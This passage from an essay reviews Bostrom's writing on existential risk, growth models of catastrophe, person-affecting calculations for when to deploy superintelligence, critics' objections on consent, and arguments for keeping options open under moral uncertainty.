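In this model, a growing society may first become more dangerous and then safer, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety, even if they care little about distant generations. Aschenbrenner used Carl Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for the middle period, when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky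 and it is growth that leads to safety", because faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through this period sooner.

The 2024 version, written with Philip Trammell, starts with a simpler argument. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and society has to pass through every level. If one stretch takes 100 years at a risk of 0.1 percent per year, humanity has a 9.5 percent chance of dying out during it. If people develop technology twice as fast, the stretch lasts only 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9 percent. If they stop forever at any level with some risk, extinction is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if they repeated the century often enough, they would presumably die out.

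Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the yearly risk of catastrophe falls fast enough. If it started at one in 1,000 and halved every century, the risks of all future years would add up to about 0.144, and the chance of never suffering one would be e^(−0.144), or about 87 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let a planner choose how much consumption to give up for safety. The risk falls fast enough if two conditions hold. Whenever technology advances, society must be able to lower the risk by spending all the extra output on safety, and the value of an extra dollar must fall by more than half whenever consumption doubles. In their simulation, the present risk is about 0.1 percent per year and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-run survival is 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

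### Replies to the growth argument

One reply, from a commenter in the EA Forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, is that people could devote more resources to safety without changing the speed of growth. The commenter thought that most people concerned about existential risk were already trying to do this. The simulation supports the reply, since cutting the risk by a tenth in every future year would raise the chance of survival from 65 to about 68 percent, roughly four times the benefit of the ten-year leap.

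The commenter also suggested that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and would rise to a very high peak before falling. Whether it is better depends on what one wants. Suppose humanity has only a 10 percent chance of getting past the peak, while stagnation carries a risk of one in 10,000 per year forever. Under stagnation, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries should choose stagnation, but anyone who hopes for a future of a billion years should accept the 10 percent chance.

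Bostrom's argument for safety also depends on risk eventually falling, which is uncertain. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high level of existential risk greatly reduces the value of lowering it. If humanity faces a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in every century forever, it can expect to complete four more centuries. Removing all the risk from the present century would raise that to five. The extra century is worth having, but its value is not astronomical.

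The growth models also assume that everything speeds up together, whereas in practice people may speed up research on pathogens much more than research on vaccines. And the models with a planner assume good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that governments' response to existential risk is far from optimal, and accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could make faster growth more dangerous. They do not oppose strict regulation of risky technologies. In their model, growth helps partly because it brings such regulation sooner.

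Transition risk weakens the argument further. Suppose developing each of ten new technologies has a 1 percent chance of destroying humanity. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, whether it develops them over a decade or a millennium. Faster development raises the risk if working on two at once is more than twice as dangerous as working on one. Never developing them would be safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore found no general answer for transition risk. The latest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. They object to earlier studies that treated stagnation as perfectly safe, which it cannot be if any dangerous technology already exists.

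The argument is convincing against stopping forever but much weaker against a temporary pause. In the simple model, where risk depends only on the level of technology, a pause of t years multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−ht), where h is the annual risk at the level where people stop. Pausing for a century at an annual risk of 0.1 percent would reduce humanity's chance of survival by 9.5 percent, while pausing for a century after the risk had fallen to one in a million per year would reduce it by 0.01 percent.

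### Changing the order of technologies

Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and he wrote in 2002 that without technology the chance of avoiding every such catastrophe would be nil. He also doubted that governments could stop a technology with large commercial potential, especially if it needed no rare materials or big factories. Some bans, such as those on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, can be useful even if a few people break them, but a ban on self-replicating robots that could consume the biosphere might fail completely after one violation.

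He thought people had more control over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He proposed what he called differential technological development, trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

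The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if the overall pace stays the same. Suppose a weapon and a defence against it will both exist within ten years, and the weapon without the defence creates a 2 percent risk of extinction per year. If the weapon comes at the start and the defence at the end, humanity has an 18 percent chance of dying out before the defence arrives. If the defence comes first, humanity avoids that risk and still has both technologies at the end of the decade.

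Aschenbrenner presented his equation as a formal version of this idea, because risk in the equation depends on how fast safety grows relative to consumption. Bostrom and the growth economists therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both want humanity to get through the dangerous period, but Bostrom put more weight on which technologies come first.

People can also be wrong about the best order in which to develop technologies. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and help develop defences against nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules. By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, he considered the state risks of waiting low compared with the transition risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. That was a major reason he thought fast progress in computer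 hardware was broadly undesirable.

Differential development can extend beyond technology. In 2002 Bostrom also recommended peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper. In 2013 he added that humanity might be doomed if it gained certain powers before it had enough insight and coordination to handle them. But he warned that a system able to monitor everyone, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would create serious existential risks of its own.

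### The rocket

In 2013, Bostrom compared humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time, although wind and weather will eventually destroy it, and it can coast in space for a very long time. In between, it is burning fuel and cannot stay where it is for long. The crew could reduce the thrust and hover for a while, but the rocket would crash when the fuel ran out. They would do better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

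Bostrom concluded that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. A policy can make the present condition last longer and still lower the chance of ever reaching a safe one. An unprotected pause for moral philosophy would prolong a dangerous condition, since people would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses during the pause.

The rocket comparison does not show that humanity should always go faster. Engineers can calculate the best rate of burning fuel, but, as Bostrom said, nobody knows how to minimize existential risk. A rocket's crew also know where they want to go. Bostrom attached his footnote on the need for continued philosophical deliberation to this passage, so he evidently expected people to think about values during the ascent as well as afterwards.

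He gave three reasons to expect less danger after a successful ascent. A civilization with many self-sustaining space colonies could survive a disaster on any one planet, it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and it would be better at foreseeing trouble. The first reason poses a problem for a long reflection, because settling space is one of the steps people might want to postpone. A few colonies within the solar system could provide some of the protection without deciding what happens to other galaxies, but they would not help against a danger that could reach all of them.

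Suppose humanity needs 100 years to make itself safe and 10,000 years to work out what is good. The background risk is one in 1,000 per year until the safety work is finished and one in a million per year afterwards. If people deliberate first, they have about one chance in 24,000 of completing both tasks, compared with about a 90 percent chance if they make themselves safe first. An extra one-off risk of 10 percent from the safety work would lower the latter chance only to about 81 percent, so they should still begin the long deliberation only after the danger has fallen.

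## What delay costs people alive today

Nobody alive today would see the end of a 10,000-year pause. This hardly affects the case for safety made so far, because the eight billion people alive today are very few compared with everyone who might live later. On a person-affecting view, however, they are most of the people who count, so it no longer follows that safety should always come before speed. Bostrom discussed this in the last part of "Astronomical Waste" (2003).

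Bostrom imagined a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 will live long enough to use the resources of space, sudden extinction takes about 40 years from each of them, a total of 240 billion years of life. On the impersonal view, with his most cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives of a century each, the loss is about four million times as large. He considered the smaller loss a terrible disaster, but one roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so it is not obvious where this utilitarian should direct her efforts. If she is a gifted malaria researcher, she should probably keep working on malaria.

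### A small chance of a very long life

Bostrom then questioned the assumption that nobody alive today would benefit. Researchers might learn to halt and reverse ageing within a few decades, or technology might suddenly start to advance extremely fast, which some futurists call the singularity. He argued that technological forecasts have a poor record, so nobody should be more than about 99 percent sure that such breakthroughs will come too late.

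How much living people would gain is less clear. A share in a galaxy might add little to anyone's welfare, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But Bostrom thought advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why these should lose their value beyond some level. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion subjective years gives an expected ten million years, 250,000 times the 40 years a person would lose to extinction.

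People alive today might survive until technology can greatly extend their lives. Extinction would destroy that chance, which gives a person-affecting utilitarian more reason to care about safety. But someone who dies of old age a year before the technology arrives loses the chance just as completely. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers and should emphasize speed.

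The laboratory discussed earlier could bring advanced technology forward by ten years but would add one chance in a million of extinction. On the impersonal view, the expected loss was at least a hundred times the gain. If the technology stops ageing and disease, however, the expected gain for people alive today is far larger than the loss. About 170,000 people die every day, so ten years' delay means roughly 600 million deaths, most of which the technology might have prevented. One chance in a million of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

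The 2003 argument for speed depends on the breakthrough extending lives enormously. If it gave people 1,000 years instead of a billion, a 1 percent chance of it would be worth only ten years, and speed would be a modest concern unless the chance were much higher.

Bostrom noted in 2002 that even a smooth transition to a posthuman future might count as an existential disaster if it came too late for almost everyone now alive. By that standard, a long reflection that delayed advanced technology by millennia could be a catastrophe even if it led to the right values.

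### A 97 percent risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out the person-affecting side of the argument in detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Similarly, superintelligence might kill everyone, or it might help researchers cure the diseases and ageing that will otherwise kill everyone now alive.

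His simplest model compares building superintelligence at once with never building it. An average person has about 40 years left without it, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is in the early thirties. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

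If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.971.

So the gamble lengthens the average life at any risk below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, people have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, for an average of 42, slightly more than the 40 they give up.

The threshold is lower if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a person's life, the highest worthwhile risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the figure would be 67 percent.

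### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, the danger falls by a fixed proportion each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m₀ equal to 0.025 and m₁ about 0.0007. People should go ahead once the danger has fallen to

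(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining danger each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 percent. At that level, another year of work would lower the danger by about two percentage points, but one person in forty would die during the year, and those deaths would cancel the benefit. If the danger starts at 50 percent, reaching the threshold takes 9.4 years.

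| Remaining danger removed per year | Best delay if danger starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

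These are Bostrom's figures except for the 31.4 years. His table has 14.3 there, apparently by mistake, since his own formula gives 31.4.

The best delay is often zero, and when waiting helps, it is typically a few years. It is longest when the danger is very high and safety work is slow but still useful, because fast work finishes early and very slow work makes waiting of little benefit. If researchers can remove only 1 percent of the danger a year, the best delay is zero even when going ahead is as likely as not to kill everyone.

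The model probably overstates how many people alive today would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right life expectancy, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day are only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now. Using 0.8 percent in the formula raises the delay from 9.4 years to about 19. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

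Discounting the future lengthens the optimal delay in this model, because the centuries people hope to gain lose more of their value than the decades they already expect. A discount rate of 3 percent a year raises the delay from 9.4 years to 11.3. If researchers remove only 1 percent of the danger a year, the same discount rate changes the optimal choice from going ahead at once to waiting 29 years.

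The prospect of a better life is a reason to hurry. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, those two delays fall to 6.7 years and zero, even with the same discounting. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry too, since impatient people want the better life soon. But with safety progress of 10 percent a year and the same discount rate, people should never go ahead while the danger is above about 34 percent, however good they expect life to be afterwards, because another year of safety work would improve their chance of getting there.

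Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When Bostrom accounts for this aversion to risk, the two delays become 8.4 and 4.4 years, which is not a radical change.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety work may also progress faster at some times than others. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet fully deployed it, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work.

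In one of his scenarios, the danger starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year for the five years it takes to build the system. It then falls by 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year, after which progress slows again. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists, which leaves a danger of about 20 percent. If developers could build the system immediately, they should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. The danger at the end would then be about 26 percent, but reducing it by another six percentage points would not justify waiting five more years.

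Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He adds that the length of the pause should depend on the results of safety tests. A fixed release date would be too late for a system that kept passing the tests and too early for one that kept failing them.

He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If governments pause too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Work may move to secret programmes or less cautious countries. A government may build an enforcement apparatus so strong that society becomes more totalitarian, or a temporary ban may become permanent.

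Bostrom does not retract his 2003 conclusion here. The two papers give different advice because he counts different people in each. In this analysis he adopts the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for future work, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy. In a footnote he still describes "Astronomical Waste" as showing that even very long delays could be best on the impersonal view if they reduce existential risk.

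The person-affecting calculation matters even to people who reject it, because whoever decides may care mainly about staying alive. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors should be willing to take greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

### Who takes the risk

Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, where several readers objected to its starting point. One compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of someone who wants to stay alive and does not mind killing others to do so, and argued that earlier generations could have used such reasoning to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. Such reasoning would not justify every gamble, however. A potion with a 1 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 99 percent chance of killing everyone yields 14 years on average, less than the 40 years people can already expect. With a 5 percent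 chance of success, the average would be 70 years, but most people would still be horrified if a king made his subjects drink the potion.

In the discussion, Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more plausible view, or a group in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly of moral theories. He would not argue that it was correct, or that it was the view he would endorse all things considered. He also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia. His critic replied that governments plan decades or even centuries ahead on climate policy and nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that they still come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. Both observations seem right, but neither supports complete indifference to whether anyone comes after us.

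In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's choice of perspective a "kind of deniability clause". Bostrom can say that he was only following the assumptions, but he chose to publish this analysis and postpone the other. Häggström fears that AI developers will read the paper as encouragement. His complaint about Bostrom's priorities and the paper's likely effects is reasonable, though it does not show that the calculations are wrong. Bostrom conceded on LessWrong that people might well quote him carelessly.

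Häggström's more serious objection is about consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and many also care about future generations. Exposing them to the risk because it raises their life expectancy would be paternalistic. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

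On LessWrong, Bostrom answered a similar objection to his comparison with surgery by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the risks can inform it. That is a good defence of doing the calculation. But unlike a heart patient who refuses an operation, a person who refuses superintelligence may get it anyway if somebody else builds it.

Another reader objected to how the model adds up gains and losses. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the risk represent the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. The simple model would then equally favour killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live 1,400 years. The reader thought this monstrous, and added that anyone who cares about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble even worse, since the surviving 3 percent could at least have descendants.

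Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same. His later models are more cautious, as he says, but they can still favour large risks. With an initial danger of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, people would go ahead when the danger was still 32 percent.

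Going ahead with superintelligence would benefit some living people more than others. A woman of 85 may have about a 10 percent chance of dying within the year. If safety work removes a tenth of the danger each year, the formula implies that she should go ahead once the danger falls to about 48 percent. A healthy woman of 20 already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so for her own survival she should wait until she is older and the danger is much smaller. If the 85-year-old gets her way, the younger woman bears a large risk mainly for the older woman's benefit.

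Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay further. He rejects the opposing idea that nobody gains much from living beyond about 70, which would favour the young and a longer wait. People may find extra years unattractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might remove both.

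Even a limited concern for future generations changes the model's result considerably. One LessWrong reader tested this by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With an initial danger of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, this would reduce life expectancy from about 910 years to 819. People could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the chance of extinction would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

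### What has to wait

On the person-affecting view, some long reflections are much worse than others. Suppose doctors could already stop ageing, but a world government withheld the treatment while people spent 10,000 years working out what was good. An average person alive today would lose 1,360 expected years of life, 34 times what someone with 40 years left would lose to sudden extinction.

Suppose everyone gets the treatment and only irreversible decisions are delayed, such as claiming other galaxies or giving a government or a machine permanent power to enforce one set of values. Living people would lose very little. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so they could not reach it in 1,400 years. Only those who hope to live for billions of years, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument, have much to lose from delaying the settlement of space.

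People alive today may also gain from delay. Several LessWrong readers complained that Bostrom's models treat death as the worst outcome, although a regime with advanced technology could keep people alive and miserable. The longer people expect to live, the more reason they have, for their own sake, to avoid lock-in. Someone with 40 years left might hope to outlive a tyrant, but someone with 1,400 years left could spend almost all of them under whatever system her contemporaries had made permanent.

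Curing ageing early is also one of the best ways to make a long pause bearable for people alive today, because fewer of them would die waiting. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90 percent, they might reasonably postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would still be alive at the end. In the model with a 50 percent initial danger and 10 percent progress a year, raising life expectancy from 40 to 400 years by means other than superintelligence would lengthen the best delay from 9.4 years to about 32.

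Living people would still prefer a much shorter reflection than 10,000 years if its benefits came only at the end. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 93 percent of them would survive a reflection of one century, about half would survive one of 1,000 years, and only about one in 1,300 would survive the full 10,000. They also have reason to insist on a way to end the reflection. Bostrom warns that people may keep putting off the deployment of superintelligence. A society of healthy and comfortable people could do the same with any hard decision about its future.

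The benefits of superintelligence may be inseparable from the irreversible decisions. In Bostrom's models, the same launch brings both the cure for ageing and the danger of extinction. If only a fully deployed superintelligence can provide the cure, and deploying it also settles whose values prevail, people cannot get the cure while postponing the decision about values. Bostrom thinks that less general AI, or specialized uses that stop short of full deployment, might produce the medical breakthroughs instead, but he does not count on it.

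The impersonal view can conflict directly with the interests of people alive today. Suppose that waiting a century would raise the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 percent, with no added danger in the meantime. On the impersonal view, that gain would easily justify the wait. But nearly everyone alive today would die before the launch, including many whom an earlier launch might have saved.

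## Keeping options open while we are unsure what is valuable

Maxipok and the case for patience imply that humanity can take its time, but they give no particular reason to use that time to think about what is good. Bostrom gave one in two short sections of his 2013 paper. People may be wrong about what is valuable, and they can correct the error only if they remain able to notice it and change course.

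### Moral doubt as a source of risk

Bostrom applied his reasoning about the lion's cave to doubts about value, using his example of an event that reduces biodiversity and has no other effect that matters. If you are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, you have a reason to prevent the loss, even if biodiversity in fact has no value of its own.

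This is hard to dispute, because the event is worse on some moral views and better on none. Most important choices are less clear. Suppose everyone could move permanently into machines that produce pleasant dreams, and engineers know exactly how the machines would work. A hedonist would welcome the plan. Someone who thinks that friendship and achievement must be real to be worth much would consider it almost as bad as extinction. If you think there is a 20 percent chance that the hedonist is wrong, the plan carries a 20 percent existential risk, even though you know all the facts. Bostrom accepted that an outcome counts as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if there would actually be nothing wrong with it.

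But there is also an 80 percent chance that the hedonist is right, so it isn't enough to point out that the plan might be a catastrophe. Bostrom thought it clear that people should take moral uncertainty into account, but he left open exactly how. In an Oxford talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) described one method he favoured, the moral parliament. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. They might agree to let volunteers try the dream machines for a year and then come out.

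To show how much can depend on moral error alone, Bostrom imagined a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. He pointed out that even if everyone agreed on the wish and it was carried out without mistakes, one serious existential risk would remain, because people might choose a future that seems the best of all at the time but is dismally flawed.

Agreement does not remove this risk, because people can all make the same mistake. If the genie had visited medieval Europe, people might have agreed to wish for a world in which nobody could ever fall into heresy. Their descendants could perhaps correct the mistake if he came back every century, and it would not be an existential catastrophe. But if he came only once, cautious people might wish to become wiser and make the larger decision later. Bostrom went on to recommend something very similar, though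 he did not discuss that wish.

### The argument for keeping options open

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Our present understanding of value may be confused. We may not know what would count as a great success for humanity, or even be able to imagine the best futures.
2. Later people could understand value better than we do.
3. Some losses, such as extinction or a permanent tyranny, would leave nobody able to act on that better understanding.
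4. We should therefore preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly.

Bostrom did not number these steps, and he left the claim about later people largely implicit. He thought the best way to make a valuable future more likely was probably to ensure that there will be a future humanity "with great powers and a propensity to use them wisely". He wrote that this requires preventing any existential catastrophe.

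So he arrived at the same advice as maxipok without adding up 10¹⁶ future lives. People who doubt that twice as many happy lives are twice as good can still accept the argument if they think humanity's future matters and that they may be wrong about what would make it good.

The argument for keeping options open also goes further than maxipok. Followers of maxipok may have no reason to resist a world government that locks in a pleasant but unambitious way of life. But people living under that government could no longer change course if they discovered something better. Anyone who wants to preserve that ability has a reason to oppose the lock-in, even before knowing how good the way of life is.

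### Values we cannot yet appreciate

The claim that later people could understand value better is the easiest to doubt, because they might simply have different values. Bostrom had suggested an answer ten years earlier in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), an essay on the movement that hopes to improve human beings through technology. The essay uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A man who has never heard music may have no wish to hear it, but it can still be one of his values if he would want to want it once he knew it well.

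People can therefore be wrong about their own values, even if there are no moral facts independent of what people would want. Bostrom concluded that some ways of living that require much greater capacities than ours might already be valuable to us, although we cannot yet appreciate them. He compared us to chimpanzees, who cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. He also suggested that philosophers may have failed to agree on the big questions because human brains aren't good enough to answer them.

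Bostrom thought there were limits to what education and philosophical contemplation could achieve, and that a "careful, incremental exploration" of enhanced ways of living might be indispensable. If he was right, people with present abilities could debate for 10,000 years and still miss what matters most. This is a problem for anyone who wants to settle questions of value before making large changes, because people may have to change themselves to learn the answers, and some of those changes may be hard to reverse.

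The essay also contains reasons not to wait. Bostrom wanted as many living people as possible to benefit from enhancement, so he favoured moving forward as quickly as possible, other things being equal. He distrusted collective decisions about how to improve people, citing eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism, and preferred to let individuals choose. He did recommend being willing to keep re-examining assumptions, and he considered global security nonnegotiable. Still, the essay suggests that people would start experimenting soon rather than postpone the largest changes until humanity had reached a shared view.

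### Four conditions

By 2013 Bostrom had a more definite idea of what humanity needs before it can steer well. He listed four conditions and explained what each contributes. The last column of the table below illustrates what might happen if one condition were missing while the other three were met.

| Condition | What it contributes | What might happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement | People can predict the results of their options and understand what these would mean for human values | They choose a future that turns out very differently from what they expected |
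| Far greater ability to solve global coordination problems | More options | Countries that would all prefer to leave other stars alone race to claim them |
| Far greater technology and physical resources | More options | People know what a good future requires but cannot build it |
| Values that escape corruption on the way and, if possible, improve | People are more likely to want to realize human values | A brilliant, rich and united civilization devotes itself to something worthless |

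Uncorrupted values are especially important because intelligence, coordination and technology help people achieve bad aims as well as good ones. Uncorrupted values are also the hardest of the four to assess. A slaveholder in 1750 might have said that his abolitionist descendants had corrupt values, while people whom a government had brainwashed into loving it might consider their new values an improvement. We therefore can't judge a change in values simply by the values people held before it or after it.

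In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had suggested a safeguard he called a safety pact. Before altering your mind, you give people you trust the power to reverse the change if they think your earlier self would not have approved of it. If you were a mind running on a computer, you could appoint a copy of yourself. This would protect you against accidents, but the copy might also undo a real moral improvement that your earlier self was too prejudiced to approve of. A copy of the slaveholder, for example, would have turned him back into a slaveholder.

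It may be better to judge how people came to change their values. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) thinks our present values are no doubt badly mistaken in various ways, but that starting from them might still offer the best chance of a morally good future. He describes a view on which it would not matter if our descendants became very unlike us, as long as they did so "for the right reasons". Good arguments seem to be a right reason to change one's mind, unlike a drug in the water supply. Many real changes, such as those that come from growing up rich, fall in between.

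Bostrom did not say how to reach the four conditions. He thought humanity would ultimately need more technology, insight and coordination, but that the shortest path there might not be the best one.

### The twenty-ninth note

The passage closest to the long reflection is a note near the end of the paper. Bostrom began it by writing that people would ideally acquire the means of collective euthanasia, in the fairly unlikely case that they decided "after long and careful collective deliberation" that a quick end was preferable to continued existence. He added that having the means might be beneficial only if people had first become wise enough not to use them by mistake.

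He then emphasized the need for continued philosophical deliberation, for conditions that would help people "find the truth about central normative issues eventually", and for avoiding "irrevocable mistakes in the meantime". These three aims make up most of the idea of the long reflection.

Bostrom's remark about euthanasia shows how much he was willing to leave open. His definition counts any premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, so a literal follower of maxipok would have to oppose even a wise decision to end humanity before technological maturity. In the note, however, he allows that careful deliberation could justify that decision. He had already allowed for this in 2002, when he counted only "erroneous collective suicide" as an existential risk, and an extremely improbable one. Whether collective suicide is a catastrophe therefore depends on a question of value that people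 might answer wrongly.

Mogensen cites two philosophers who think humanity's end might be good. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people, and Todd May thinks human extinction might be desirable because people torment so many animals. Someone who is inclined to agree but unsure still has a reason to wait, because humanity could choose extinction later but could not reverse it. That reason is weaker if waiting involves a great deal of suffering, or if people in the worst futures would probably be unable or unwilling to choose extinction, as the EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues.

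Bostrom asked people to avoid only the irrevocable steps that are mistakes. Avoiding all irrevocable steps would be impossible, because people take them all the time. A dam may permanently flood a valley, for example, and nobody can uninvent printing. But people who are confused about what is valuable cannot always tell which irrevocable steps are mistakes. To follow his advice, they would probably have to hold back from the largest ones, including some that would have turned out well.

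### A race that nobody could stop

Bostrom had already described one such step in 2002. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that a race to settle space could use up the resources of the universe, because competition would favour settlers who put everything they had into sending out more probes. Bostrom warned that such a race could be "difficult or impossible to halt" once it had begun, and that the only feasible protection might be to prevent it from starting.

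Stopping would be hard. If somebody launches a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, and one year later a world government radios an order to turn back, the order will take 99 years to catch up. By then the probe may have reached a star and copied itself, and it may not be designed to respond to such an order.

In 2004 Bostrom suggested that a singleton, such as a world government, could postpone wide-ranging space settlement until it had the technology to remain stable over cosmic distances. The singleton would not have to ban new ways of living, because it could intervene later if one turned out badly.

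These early warnings call for the same restraint as the long reflection, but mostly for a different reason. Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate things people already value, such as play, love and consciousness. In 2013 he also wanted to protect people's ability to discover values they do not yet recognize. A treaty against claiming other stars could serve both purposes.

### Having options, undoing choices and choosing well

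Having many options is only part of what Bostrom wanted in his section "Keeping our options alive". Suppose a student does not know whether to become a doctor or a violinist. If ten colleges admit her, she has many options, but they won't help her much if she has to pick at random and can never switch. She can undo her choice if her college lets her change course after a year, and she is likely to choose well if she has worked in a hospital, played in an orchestra and found out what she cares about.

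Humanity could also have one of these advantages without the others. The genie gives people every option but no second chance. A peaceful society without advanced technology might be able to undo almost anything it did but would have few futures to choose from. Wise citizens under a permanent dictatorship might know what was good but be unable to bring it about.

One person's new option can destroy everyone else's, so more options are not always better. Bostrom compared discovering technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Somebody may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, but they require material that is rare and expensive to produce.

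Corrupted values can make a choice permanent even when people are physically able to undo it. Suppose everyone starts taking a drug that makes them content with whatever they have. They could stop at any time, but nobody would want to, so the choice would be permanent in practice unless some people could still see what was wrong with it.

Choosing well may take longer than anyone expects. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom discussed "crucial considerations", ideas that would completely change a person's plans, as when a hiker discovers that her compass needle has come loose. He used the question of whether to vote to show how they can accumulate. You should vote to help put the better candidate in office. But one vote will almost certainly make no difference, so you should stay at home. Yet the result affects millions of people, so even a tiny chance of deciding it makes voting worthwhile. However,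 if the election is close enough for one vote to decide it, about half the voters must be wrong about the candidates, and you may be no better a judge than they are. Bostrom continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think he had reached the last one.

Bostrom offered some partial remedies, including "Don't act precipitously, particularly in ways that are irrevocable." He also recommended building civilization's capacity to deliberate wisely, and perhaps paying less attention to people's powers and more to how they are likely to use them. This is good advice for people who keep finding reasons to change their minds, but if they always expect to find another, they will never act and will get no benefit from the options they kept open.

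Bostrom's argument about options gives people a positive reason to deliberate, which maxipok and the case for patience do not, because options are worth much more to people who understand what is valuable. But he did not say how long people should deliberate, how they should reach a conclusion or what institution should prevent irrevocable steps in the meantime. Governments could follow his advice either by paying for more moral philosophy and agreeing not to claim other stars for a few decades, or by postponing every major irreversible decision for a million years.

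## When an open option is worth having

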